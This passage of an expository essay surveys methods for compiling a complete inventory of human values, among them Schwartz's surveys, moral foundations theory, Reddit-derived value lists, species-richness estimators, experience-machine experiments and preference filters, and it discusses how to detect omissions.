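Some of these differences come from the purpose of each list. Many people want power over others, but a philosopher listing what governments should guarantee has good reason to leave it out. Other gaps have practical causes. The United Nations' Human Development Index covers income, basic education and not dying early, and Alkire explains that its designers chose these partly because comparable figures existed for most countries. They could have thought friendship just as important but been unable to include it without such figures.

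### Schwartz's surveys

Psychologists can ask people what they value instead of relying on their own reflection. In 1973 Milton Rokeach published a survey of 36 values, gathered from earlier writing, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits. He tried to make the list reasonably comprehensive but said he could not yet claim to have succeeded.

In *Universals in the content and structure of values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (1992) asked whether anyone could identify a comprehensive set of values. He started from three problems every society faces: meeting people's biological needs, coordinating what they do, and keeping the group going. From these he derived ten types of value: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Benevolence is concern for the people one is close to, and universalism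 is concern for all people and for nature. Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations and guide a person's life, so thirst and a preference for blue ties are not values.

Schwartz's questionnaire has 56 items. He chose 52 to represent his ten types of values and added four in case there was an eleventh, spirituality. People rate each item as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 for supreme importance down to 0 for none, or −1 if it is opposed to their values. The 1992 study covered 20 countries. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) reported on 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Schoolteachers or university students made up 83 of the samples, and Schwartz notes that the test covers only contemporary literate cultures.

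For each sample he drew a map of the 56 values, placing two values close together if people who rated one highly also tended to rate the other highly. He counted a type as present if he could draw a boundary around a group of values and had expected at least 70 per cent of them to express that type. All ten types had separate regions in 29 per cent of samples. In 84 per cent, each type had either its own region or one it shared with a neighbour. The types form a rough circle, with those that tend to conflict, such as achievement and benevolence, on opposite sides.

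### The check for missing values

Schwartz also encouraged his collaborators to add values from their own cultures that they thought he had missed, and they did so in 19 samples. In Poland, four values about good citizenship formed a new region between security and conformity on the teachers' map, but fell within security on the students' map. Every other addition fell within an existing region, for example chastity in tradition and cleverness in achievement. Schwartz's later overview, *Basic Human Values*, reports that researchers in 18 countries had added items without revealing another basic value.

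He also looked for gaps. When he removed all the values in one part of the circle, an empty area appeared on the map, but the full questionnaire produced no large empty area. He concluded that no major type of value was missing, though he called this "no definitive proof".

The check was a serious attempt to find omissions, and few compilers have done as much. But it could miss several kinds of value:

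- A value with no close relatives. A region needs several values, and even under the relaxed rule that Schwartz used for spirituality it needed three. If a researcher added a single value unlike any of the others, it would simply land in whichever region was nearest.
- A value that everyone holds equally strongly. The maps depend on correlations, and a rating that never varies can't correlate with anything. If everyone gave "not being in agony" a 7, the map could not show where it belonged.
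- A value that the researchers shared a blind spot about. A collaborator in a slave-holding society might not have thought of adding freedom for slaves.

A value also isn't redundant just because it falls in an existing region. People who value chastity tend to value tradition, but someone could love old festivals and care nothing for chastity. Schwartz's security type includes both "clean" and "national security", yet having one doesn't make up for lacking the other.

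### Spirituality and the refined list

Schwartz found a separate region for spirituality in only 42 per cent of samples, or about 41 of 97, so he dropped it as a type that people did not reliably recognise across cultures. This was reasonable because he was looking for universal types, but a complete inventory should also include values that only some people hold. The individual items stayed in the questionnaire, but "a spiritual life" was grouped with benevolence in 57 per cent of samples, so a summary by type would often record a religious person's devotion as kindness to friends.

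The biggest revision, *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012), came twenty years after the original study. It divided the same circle into 19 values and tested them on 6,059 people in ten countries. Most of the extra values came from splitting old ones, such as security, which became personal security and societal security. This split mattered because earlier research in Italy, Spain and Germany had found that valuing a stable society strongly predicted the belief that immigration does harm, but valuing one's own safety didn't predict it at all.

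Universalism had combined tolerance, concern for society and the protection of nature. Suppose a woman rates protecting forests at 7 and tolerating strangers at 1, while her neighbour rates both at 4. If universalism is the average of the two ratings, both people score 4. The original questionnaire had asked about nature, but anyone who read only the ten scores would miss this difference.

Schwartz acknowledged in 1992 that his division of the circle of values was arbitrary. The 2012 paper allows researchers to use all 19 values, the original ten, four broad groups or even two. It also quotes an earlier comparison of the circle to the continuum of colours. On this view, there is little point in asking how many values there really are. However finely researchers divide the circle, though, it could still leave something out, as a wheel of hues leaves out brightness.

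Researchers still use the original ten value types. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and 106 language models in a space with one dimension for each type. It concludes that the models' values cluster much more tightly than people's. Because spirituality has no dimension of its own, the comparison can't show whether models also cluster more tightly on it.

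### Starting from the dictionary

A different method starts with every value word in a language, on the assumption that people have words for whatever matters to them. A dictionary should therefore contain values that no theorist would think of. In 2002 Toivo Aavik and Jüri Allik collected value words from Estonian, reduced them to a manageable number, and asked people how important each one was as a principle in their lives. The ratings formed six groups: benevolence, self-enhancement, broad-mindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realisation. Several closely resemble Schwartz's types, but broad-mindedness is only one item within his universalism type, and self-realisation has no type of its own.

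In 2003 Walter Renner did a similar study in Austria, starting from ordinary words. One of his five groups of values was religiosity, so at least in one country, roughly what Schwartz had dropped appeared as a separate group. In 2016 Boele De Raad and colleagues compared the Austrian vocabulary of values with the Dutch and Spanish ones to look for a structure common to all three.

Dictionaries have gaps too. The word "biodiversity" dates from the 1980s, but some people cared about the variety of species before then. A language may also have many words for honour but no word for wanting a swamp left alone even if nobody visits it. Researchers can't ask people to rate thousands of words, so they also have to decide which ones are near-synonyms and drop the extras, which can remove distinctions that the language makes.

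### How moral foundations theory changed

Some inventories cover only moral values, so they would leave out other things people care about even if they listed every moral value. The best known is moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed. It originally had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

In 2012, Ravi Iyer and colleagues reported that American libertarians gave less weight than other people to the five original foundations of moral foundations theory but felt very strongly about individual freedom. Anyone who relied on the five scores would have thought that libertarians had weak moral convictions. Jonathan Haidt proposed liberty as a sixth foundation the same year.

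In 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues made a different correction, splitting fairness into equality and proportionality. Suppose two people share a £1,000 bonus, and one did three-quarters of the work. Equality gives each of them £500, while proportionality gives £750 to the one who did more and £250 to the other. Supporters of both divisions would say they care about fairness, so a single entry for it would hide what they disagree about.

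The two repairs have not produced one agreed list. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory as having six foundations, including liberty and a single entry for fairness. The questionnaire by Atari and colleagues also has six, but it has two kinds of fairness and no liberty. A combined list would have seven. None of the original entries covered liberty, while the original entry for fairness covered too much.

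### Seven rules in 60 societies

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse argue that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. From this they predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven things: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting other people's property. In 2019 they reported testing this prediction against more than 600,000 words of ethnographic records from 60 societies. Of the 962 moral judgments they found about these behaviours, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone who stole openly because it showed he was not afraid.

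Not all seven rules appeared in the records for every society, but most of them appeared in most societies, with no region standing out. This is good evidence that the seven belong on a list of widespread moral values, so it counts against false inclusion. It is much weaker evidence about omission, because the researchers were looking for those seven. If a record also described people admiring fasting or disapproving of mocking the dead, the coders had no category for it.

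A better test for an eighth value would be to collect every moral judgment in the records and count those that fit none of the seven categories. Even then, someone could argue that some of the remaining judgments fit the theory after all. For example, fasting might count as helping the group if it shows loyalty to fellow believers. That may explain why the custom exists, but a woman who fasts alone and tells nobody might say she isn't doing it out of loyalty.

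### Sixty values from an advice forum

Software can now extract values from far more text than human coders could read. Russo and colleagues selected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel or a decision and ask whether they were in the wrong. The dilemmas came with 51,776 judgments from other users, most of them with reasons. The researchers had language models judge the same dilemmas, and another language model then picked out the values in the explanations from both people and models. It found 3,783 different expressions of values, many as specific as "emotional well-being of your brother".

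To get from 3,783 expressions to a usable list, Russo and colleagues converted each one into a string of numbers, so that expressions with similar meanings were close together. They then grouped these step by step. The standard method starts with every expression in its own group and keeps joining the two groups that are closest. Each step reduces the number of groups by one, so after $m$ steps the number left is

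$$k = 3783 - m$$

The expressions influence which groups join first, but they do not determine when to stop joining them. Russo and colleagues used the 73 groups that remain after 3,710 steps. Five annotators then moved some expressions, removed incoherent ones and merged overlapping groups, leaving 60 values. Four of the five proposed the same final list.

They chose 73 because it gave the best silhouette score, a measure of how well separated the groups are. For one expression the score is

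$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is its average distance from the rest of its own group and $b$ is its average distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the expression clearly belongs where it is, and a score near 0 means that it could almost as easily go next door. The best average was 0.09. An expression with that score is only about 10 per cent further from the neighbouring group than from its own. So the forum's language doesn't contain 73 distinct clumps waiting for someone to count them, and a slightly stricter or looser rule could easily have produced a different number.

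The final list keeps "care" separate from "compassion", and "autonomy" separate from "freedom". A compiler who treated each pair as synonyms would list 58 values from the same evidence. Any statistical estimate of how many values remain unseen also depends on what counts as a separate value.

Other researchers combine values by different rules. Schwartz's maps group values that the same people tend to hold, so they place chastity with tradition even though the words mean different things. Curry and colleagues group rules that solve the same problem of cooperation. Dividing fairness into equality and proportionality instead separates two ideas that share a word. None of these rules is wrong, but each gives a different number of values for the same people.

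Merging also discards information. If "emotional well-being of your brother" becomes "well-being", the entry no longer records whose well-being it is, which Ross would say can be the most important part. Some merging is necessary, because an inventory with a separate entry for each person's brother would be useless. Entries such as "well-being of close relatives" would preserve the type of relationship, but they would increase the number of entries again.

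Russo and colleagues have some evidence about how much detail is useful. Before asking language models to judge a dilemma, they gave the models values that people tend to mention on that topic. The average gap between the share of people and the share of model answers calling the behaviour acceptable fell from 22 percentage points to 8. Using the six moral foundations instead of the 60 values did not improve on their earlier methods. This suggests that the shorter list misses distinctions that affect people's judgments. But the 60 values came partly from the same users' explanations, which gave them an advantage over a theory that psychologists developed elsewhere.

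The list's coverage also depends on the forum. Its users are online and willing to discuss their private lives, and they mostly write about quarrels and obligations, so someone's love of music would seldom come up. Using more language models to write the explanations would probably not fill these gaps. The ten most common of the 60 values made up 82 per cent of all mentions in the models' explanations, compared with 35 per cent in the human ones.

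A long inventory can also omit things that a short one includes. Yang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *ABench*, drew up a list of Chinese values to test language models. They took 16 values from official frameworks and sociological literature and subdivided them to produce a list of 158 entries, for example splitting harmony into harmony of body and mind and harmony between people. The 16 headings include democracy, the rule of law, dedication and environmental protection, but none is for pleasure, beauty or friendship. Some of the subdivisions may touch on these, but pleasure is one of the ten values on Schwartz's list.

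## How could one check that no value was missed?

Comparing two inventories, such as the Chinese list and Schwartz's, can reveal a value missing from one only if the other includes it. A compiler looking for values that no list includes needs a different test, and can borrow several from statistics and philosophy.

### Asking until nothing new comes up

Interviewers often stop when people no longer tell them anything new, a point they call saturation. According to *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, Glaser and Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 for a narrower purpose, to decide when a theory under construction had stopped changing. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a rule proposed by Francis and colleagues, in which researchers analyse a set number of interviews, for example ten, and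 stop once three more have added nothing. Someone compiling a list of human values could ask people to name everything they care about and follow the same rule. New values in late interviews would show that the list still had gaps.

How soon an interviewer reaches saturation depends partly on how hard she presses each person for answers. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, examined 28 sets of interviews in which people had listed everything they could think of in a category, such as fruits, holidays or things mothers do. They counted a set as saturated once they expected the next person to add less than one new item. The median set needed 75 interviews, and only five of the 28 had enough. When they kept no more than three answers from each person, the median fell to 16. So an interviewer who asks for few answers will reach saturation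 early and may conclude that there was little to find.

The 28 sets covered 18 categories, and the characteristics of a good leader are probably among the categories closest to values. In one set, 36 people named 151 of these characteristics, and only a third of the people mentioned the most common one, being a good listener. The estimated full number of characteristics was 261 under one statistical model and 1,165 under another.

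Weller and colleagues conclude that researchers rarely need every item and should look for the salient ones, which many people mention. Ten thorough interviews usually captured at least 95 per cent of the items named by at least a fifth of a group of 20. This is sensible advice for most research, but a compiler who followed it would give up on completeness. She would need about 14 interviews for a 95 per cent chance of finding a value that one person in five would mention, and about 3,000 if only one person in 1,000 would mention it.

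### Estimating what has not come up

Rather than wait for new values to stop appearing, a compiler can estimate how many are left from those that people seldom name. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed one such estimate while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. Suppose, to invent some figures, that people mention values 1,000 times in all, and that 30 values come up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next mention will be new is

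$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{30}{1000} = 3\%$$

where $f_1$ is the number of values named once and $n$ is the number of mentions. To see why, take one of the 1,000 mentions away at random and pretend that it is the next to arrive. The chance that it names a value absent from the other 999 is 30 in 1,000.

The estimate assumes that the next mention comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so it doesn't cover people the interviewers never approached. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) explain in *Rarity of Singletons Matters* that it is also unstable in small samples. In their example, someone asks a language model the same question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which occur once, so the estimated chance of a new one is 3/15, or 20 per cent. If four meanings had occurred once, the estimate would have been 27 per cent, and if two had, 13 per cent. Their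 correction moves unreliable estimates towards a neutral 50 per cent.

Even a reliable Good-Turing estimate doesn't give the number of missing values. The unseen 3 per cent of mentions could belong to a few values that come up now and then or to thousands that almost never do. The statistician Anne Chao proposed a formula for the number itself, now called Chao1, which also uses $f_2$, the number of values named exactly twice. If 30 values come up once and 15 come up twice (invented figures again), the number still unseen is at least

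$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{30^2}{2 \times 15} = 30$$

The formula ignores common values because they would turn up in almost any sample. Rare values contain almost all the information about undetected ones, as *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains for species.

According to *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, Chao proved that the formula gives a lower bound when the sample is large. A short derivation shows where the bound comes from. Suppose value $i$ comes up $\lambda_i$ times on average in a sample of this size, and that the actual count varies around this average as random events do (a Poisson distribution). The expected numbers of values named never, once and twice are then

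$$F_0 = \sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad F_1 = \sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}, \qquad F_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}$$

A standard result, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, implies that $F_1^2 \le F_0 \times 2F_2$, and therefore

$$F_0 \ge \frac{F_1^2}{2F_2}$$

The two sides are equal only if every value is equally likely to come up. But people mention their families far more readily than the survival of a dialect. A value that almost nobody would think to mention adds nearly one to $F_0$ and nearly nothing to $F_1$ or $F_2$. The formula would still give about 30 even if there were a thousand such values.

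The result also depends heavily on how the compiler treats the one-offs. If she decides that ten of the 30 are just other names for common values, $f_1$ falls to 20 and the estimate falls from 30 to about 13, without any new interviews. Biologists who identify microbes by their DNA have the opposite problem, because a misread sequence can look like a new species found once. In an interview, a joke or a misheard word could have the same effect. Chao1 is a lower bound on missing values only if the one-offs are separate values.

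### Sending two teams

Another estimate needs two teams that compile their inventories independently. Suppose one team lists 40 values, the other lists 50, and 25 values appear on both lists. These figures are invented too. The second team found 25 of the first team's 40 values, or 62.5 per cent. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 50 values are 62.5 per cent of the total, which is therefore

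$$\frac{40 \times 50}{25} = 80$$

Together, the two lists contain 65 different values, and the overlap between them implies that about 15 more are on neither. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

The calculation assumes that the second team was no more likely to find a value the first team had found than one it had missed. This assumption is usually false for people's lists. Weller and colleagues applied the method to the first two people in their fruit study and got an estimate of 45 fruits, but the full group of 33 people named 62. Almost everyone thinks of apples and oranges, so two lists overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low.

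Two teams from the same culture would probably miss the same values. Suppose that, besides the 80 values in the example, there are 40 that their society never talks about. Each team's list would be the same as before, and the estimate would still be 80 when the true total was 120.

Recruiting the second team from another culture should help, but it makes the lists harder to match. Someone has to decide whether "face" on one list is the same value as "reputation" on the other. If that person wrongly treated five matching pairs as different values, the overlap would fall from 25 to 20 and the estimate would rise from 80 to 100.

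All these sampling methods miss values that nobody would mention in an interview. People may not mention wanting to avoid agony because it seems too obvious, or wanting to see a rival fail because they are ashamed of it. Schwartz's check for missing values had a similar limit.

### Imagining that every entry is satisfied

Philosophers can test a list of values without a sample by imagining a life or a world that satisfies every entry and asking whether anything is wrong with it. If people reject it, their reasons may reveal what the list lacks. Plato does this in the *Philebus*, where Protarchus defends the view that pleasure is the good. Socrates offers him a life full of the greatest pleasures but with no memory, knowledge or power of thought. Socrates points out that Protarchus wouldn't even know he was enjoying himself and would be living like a mollusc, and Protarchus admits that he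 has no reply.

G. E. Moore quoted this passage in *Principia Ethica* in 1903, and used a related method that philosophers now call the isolation test. To find out whether something is good in itself, he imagined it existing alone and asked whether its existence would be good. He described two worlds that nobody will ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. If he was right, any list of values that contains only experiences is incomplete. Henry Sidgwick had denied that beauty was worth producing if nobody could enjoy it, so he and Moore would have drawn opposite conclusions from the same test.

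The isolation test can also identify things that were wrongly included. A banknote in an otherwise empty universe is worth nothing, so money doesn't belong on a list of things good in themselves. But testing entries one at a time won't show what is wrong with combining them, as when a man is cheerful while his brother is dying.

### The experience machine

The best-known test of this kind is the experience machine, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. He imagined that neuropsychologists could stimulate someone's brain so that she would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. He asked whether one should plug in for life. The machine would fully satisfy an inventory that listed only "pleasant experiences". Nozick expected most people to refuse it, which would suggest that they also care about other things, such as actually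 writing the novel.

Philosophers long treated this as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life go well for the person living it. Experiments since 2010 have made the matter less clear:

| Study | Choice | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original | 84% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine; real life not described | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for a maximum-security prison | 13% |
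| De Brigard | Leave the machine for life as a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | Choose for a stranger who has lived half his life in each | 45.5% |
| Rowland | Choose for a stranger who will be equally happy in each | 90% |

The philosopher Dan Weijers gave Nozick's scenario to 79 students, and 66 preferred reality (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused had rejected part of the set-up, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Refusing also keeps one's life as it is, and people tend to prefer what they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias.

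Felipe De Brigard tested for status quo bias by reversing the choice. He told students that their whole lives had taken place inside a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that only about half would leave, even for a millionaire's life in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that they valued the life they had, real or not. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still argues that status quo bias and a dislike of risk may influence people's answers. Each group in his experiment had only 24 students, so the 13 per cent who chose to leave for a life in prison were three people. Weijers points out that De Brigard never gave his students Nozick's original version, which makes it hard to measure how much the reversal changed their answers.

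Weijers tried to remove the bias himself by describing a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. When asked what Boris should do, 54.5 per cent of people said he should choose the machine, compared with 16 per cent who said they would plug in under Nozick's version. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) attributes 16 percentage points of this roughly 40-point shift to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to Boris's divided past.

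But Boris would enjoy life much more in the machine. Rowland (2017) argues in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that someone could value reality and still think he should give it up for that much pleasure. De Brigard's results fit this explanation, since more people stayed in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. Rowland therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In this version, 73 of 81 people said he should choose reality.

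The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But he did ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A more serious problem is that Boris gives up nothing for reality in this version, so someone who thinks reality probably doesn't matter might still choose it in case it does.

When one life is more pleasant than the other, people's choice between them shows how much weight they give to pleasure, and those who choose the machine may still care about other things. To test whether a list of values is missing an entry, the two lives should satisfy the existing entries equally well. Rowland's version makes the two lives equally pleasant, so his result is fairly good evidence that a list containing only pleasure is incomplete.

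The missing entry is harder to identify. In his 2018 experiments, Weijers told one group that all their family and friends had already entered machines. In that group 68 per cent would plug in, compared with 42 per cent of people who were not told this. An apparent concern for reality may therefore be partly an attachment to particular people. The same attachment could explain why De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine, because leaving might have meant losing everyone they knew.

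Some people who refuse Nozick's experience machine say they have responsibilities to others. This answer is useful evidence for someone compiling everything people value, even though a philosopher testing hedonism would count it as a mistake, because the question was what would be best for the person plugging in.

Counterexample tests will miss a gap if nobody thinks to describe it. Suppose a compiler tells people about a world in which everyone enjoys all of Frankena's goods. They will probably picture birds in the trees, though the list mentions none. Many would object if she added that humans were the only species left, but she would have to suspect what was missing before she could add it. Training in philosophy may not help much. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had ignored or embellished part of the story, compared with 39 per cent of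 other people.

### Predicting judgments about new cases

If an inventory of values includes weights, its compiler can use it to predict what people will say about cases she did not use to build it. For example, she might predict whether people think a daughter should sell the house her late father asked her to keep, and then ask them. If the inventory is missing a value, some predictions should be wrong, and the errors should have something in common.

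Suppose she tries 1,000 cases and the inventory gets 30 wrong. If the errors are scattered, people may have answered carelessly or disagreed with one another. But suppose 40 of the cases concern the wishes of someone who has died, and 24 of the errors are among them. The inventory is wrong about 60 per cent of those cases and fewer than 1 per cent of the rest, so it probably needs an entry for respecting the wishes of the dead. She would notice this only if she thought to sort the cases by whether someone in them had died. Software could sort them by thousands of features, but some patterns would appear by chance, so she would have to check them against new cases.

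A run without errors is less reassuring than it sounds. If an inventory fails in a proportion $p$ of cases, the chance that it gets $n$ randomly chosen cases right is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 1 per cent and 300 cases,

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

So even after 300 successes, a failure rate of about 1 per cent remains possible at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the highest failure rate still consistent with $n$ successes is roughly $3/n$. She would need three million successes to bring that rate down to one in a million. Even then, a gap could be ruinous if the few failures were in the cases that mattered most.

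The rule also assumes that later cases will resemble the tested ones. Testing on three hundred family quarrels would give little assurance about a case like the pill that would leave the smoker content with her craving.

An inventory can also predict people's judgments correctly for the wrong reasons. Suppose a list includes trust and reputation but omits honesty. It will still correctly predict that people condemn most lies, because liars usually risk being found out. The omission would show only when nobody could ever discover the lie, such as a false promise to a dying man with no family, and a test might include no such cases.

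Accurate predictions also don't prove that every entry in an inventory is a value. If De Brigard is right about his students, adding "keeping things as they are" to the inventory would improve its predictions of their answers, but it wouldn't show whether they value keeping things as they are or are biased toward it.

### Trying the method on the past

A compiler can also test her method on an earlier century. She applies it only to records from, say, 1785, and checks whether the inventory includes values that people only recognised later. If it misses those, she has reason to doubt the method's results for the present.

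Whether a check finds a missed value may depend on which records it covers. In about 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, but he didn't publish it, and it first appeared in print in 1978. To find his argument, someone studying the values of 1785 would have to search private papers as well as published books.

Many records have also disappeared. *Saved in translation?* applies Chao1 to medieval literature in French and Dutch. Each surviving copy of a text counts as a sighting of it, and the numbers of texts with only one or two surviving copies are used to estimate the minimum number that have vanished. A historian could use the same method to estimate how many texts she lacks, but not what was in them. The estimate would also leave out people who never had the chance to write, including most slaves.

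Another difficulty is hindsight, which makes convictions such as the Germantown protest easy to pick out. For a fair test, she would have to fix her rules before looking at the records, or give the job to software that had never encountered anything written later. She would also have to count wrong guesses. Suppose the records of a century contain 500 minority convictions, five of which most people now share. A method that listed all 500 would miss none of the five, but 99 per cent of its picks would be convictions that never spread. (These figures, too, are invented.)

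History also provides few separate trials, since perhaps ten moral changes are large and well documented enough to use. The rule of three is only rough for so few cases, but an exact calculation shows that ten successes out of ten would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 26 per cent. The test also treats present values as correct, so if people have abandoned something worth keeping since 1785, a method that predicted its loss would score well. The test cannot penalise a method for missing values that nobody has recognised yet.

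### Who decides that nothing is missing?

All these tests rely on people to recognise a gap, and those people may share the blind spot that caused it. Suppose some second-century Romans tried to list everything Romans valued. They interview citizens and slaves until nobody names anything new, and their list includes freedom, because slaves want it and former slaves are proud of it. They describe an ideal Rome with good harvests, honest courts and well-treated slaves, and hardly anyone objects. Their list predicts what people say about disputes between neighbours. When they apply their method to records from before Rome banned human sacrifice, they find the values that led to the ban.

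The inventory passes every test but omits the conviction that nobody should own another person. This might be a very serious omission if the Romans wanted to know what people would endorse on reflection, and they could not have detected it from their results. Judges from other cultures could have helped identify values that only Romans overlooked, but they would probably have helped little with slavery, since Rome's neighbours kept slaves too.

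## When does a more thorough description start counting things that are not values?

A compiler who wanted to avoid the Romans' mistake could accept more kinds of evidence and demand less of it. She could list a value even if only one person held it, read private letters as well as published books, and count what people do as well as what they say. Each step might recover a value she would otherwise have missed, but other things come in with it:

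| What she adds | What it might recover | What may come with it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | Small comforts that nobody thinks to mention | Cigarettes, or whatever the shop puts by the till |
| Private papers | Bentham's case against punishing sex between men | Grudges and prejudices |
| The wishes of people with few options | Local loyalties and pleasures | Resignation to hunger or ill-treatment |
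| Minority convictions | The Germantown protest against slavery | Objections to dancing |

Measuring choices more precisely also adds entries that are not values. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which students who had just received a free coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. In another study, workers chose a free snack for the following week, and picked unhealthy ones more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry. A compiler who wants a formula that closely fits these choices will add one term for already owning the item and another for choosing in the late afternoon. The second is plainly not something the workers value. The first is less clear, because people do care about keeping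 what is theirs, but few would defend doubling the price of a mug they had owned for a few minutes.

Some people also give up something of their own to make someone else worse off, as in the experiments with "money burning" games that Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes. This differs from paying to punish a cheat, because the victim need not have broken any rule.

Spite motivates people, so a record of what motivates people should include it. Including it may be a mistake if the record is meant to show what people would endorse on reflection, or what is worth caring about.

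### The cost of an extra entry

The compiler might decide to list everything anyway, on the grounds that omissions are worse. Suppose that leaving out a real value costs 9 and including a false one costs 1, in whatever units she likes. If a candidate has a chance $p$ of being a value, leaving it out costs $9p$ on average and including it costs $1-p$. She should include it when

$$1 - p < 9p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{10}$$

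More generally, if an omission costs $M$ and a false inclusion costs $F$, the threshold is $F/(F+M)$.

Now suppose she has 100 candidates, 20 of which are values, and she can't tell which. Each has a 1 in 5 chance of being a value, which is above the threshold. Including them all gives a total penalty of 80, one for each false entry, while excluding them all gives 20 × 9 = 180, nine for each missed value. She should include them, even though four in five of these entries will be false.

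This may be fine for an archive, whose readers can ignore entries they distrust, but it is worse for a list people use to make decisions. If a charity divided £1,000 equally among the 100 entries, £800 would go to things that aren't values.

The calculation so far treats each false entry as equally harmful, however many there are. Suppose each one also reduces the weight of every true entry on the list, and each reduction adds 0.1 to the total harm. With 80 false entries and 20 true ones, there are 1,600 reductions, which add 160. Including everything now results in a total harm of 240, so an empty list is better. The two policies are equally harmful when each reduction adds 0.0625.

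A partial list is better than either. If she picks $n$ of the candidates at random, the average cost is about

$$180 - n + 0.016\,n(n-1)$$

Each pick reduces the penalty for omissions by 1.8 and adds 0.8 for false inclusions, a net reduction of 1, and the last term is the penalty for pairs. The total is lowest, at about 164, when she lists 31 candidates. This is odd because she has no reason to prefer those 31 to the other 69.

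Some false entries also conflict directly with a true one. "Seeing my rivals suffer" conflicts with "compassion", while "a tidy desk" does not. Suppose that listing the wish to see rivals suffer would do 81 units of harm if it is not a value, and omitting it would do 9 if it is. The wish then belongs on the list only if its chance of being a value is above 90 per cent. A compiler can therefore accept harmless quirks on weaker evidence than cruel wishes, but she must first decide which wishes are cruel.

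A filter that could distinguish values from the other candidates would do far better than any of these policies. If it kept 18 of the 20 values and only 8 of the 80 other candidates, the total penalty, including pairs, would be about 40. Philosophers and economists have proposed several filters, though most weren't trying to compile an inventory.

### Desires that people want to have

Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires suggests filtering a person's desires by her own standard. The compiler keeps a desire only if she wants it to move her to act. This removes the smoker's craving without anyone else having to say that smoking is bad.

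It would also remove some of people's best motives. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, though he believes he is stealing from Jim's owner and thinks his sympathy for Jim is a weakness. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses him as an example of someone who acts well against his own judgment. A record of the desires Huck approves of would omit his sympathy and keep his respect for slave-owners' property. Similarly, a gay man whose church taught him to be ashamed might sincerely want to lose his desire for men.

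Gary Watson raised a more general objection in 1975. A second-order desire is one more desire, and it isn't clear why being about another desire should give it authority. The smoker's wish to be free of her craving probably deserves more weight than the craving, but this may be because smoking harms her. The filter would also count infants as having no values, because they have no views about their own desires.

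### Wishes that harm other people

The economist John Harsanyi argued that utilitarians should exclude some preferences because of their content, namely those that express sadism, envy, resentment or malice ("Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", in Sen and Williams, *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982). He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so it can't oblige anyone to help satisfy another person's ill will.

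Sadism and malice are easy to leave out of a description of human values. Resentment is harder to leave out, because people often resent being wronged. A slave's resentment of his owner contains a true judgment that slavery is wrong, and in a society that never discusses slavery, it might be the only evidence of that judgment. Envy can also contain a true judgment. If a nurse envies a colleague who earns twice as much for the same work, leaving her envy out of the description may also leave out her complaint that the pay is unfair.

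The welfare economist Yew-Kwang Ng goes further, arguing that social evaluation should ignore both malice and altruism, except where they affect a person's own welfare. This may be justified when adding up welfare, because a son's happiness already counts as his own, and counting his mother's wish for it as well would favour people with loving relatives. But an inventory of human values that followed the same rule would omit one of the things she values most.

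Harsanyi also wanted to set aside choices that people make in haste or great excitement. Heath (1988) objects in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* that this makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. Someone who proposes marriage in great excitement may be making a mistake, but so may someone who calmly decides not to.

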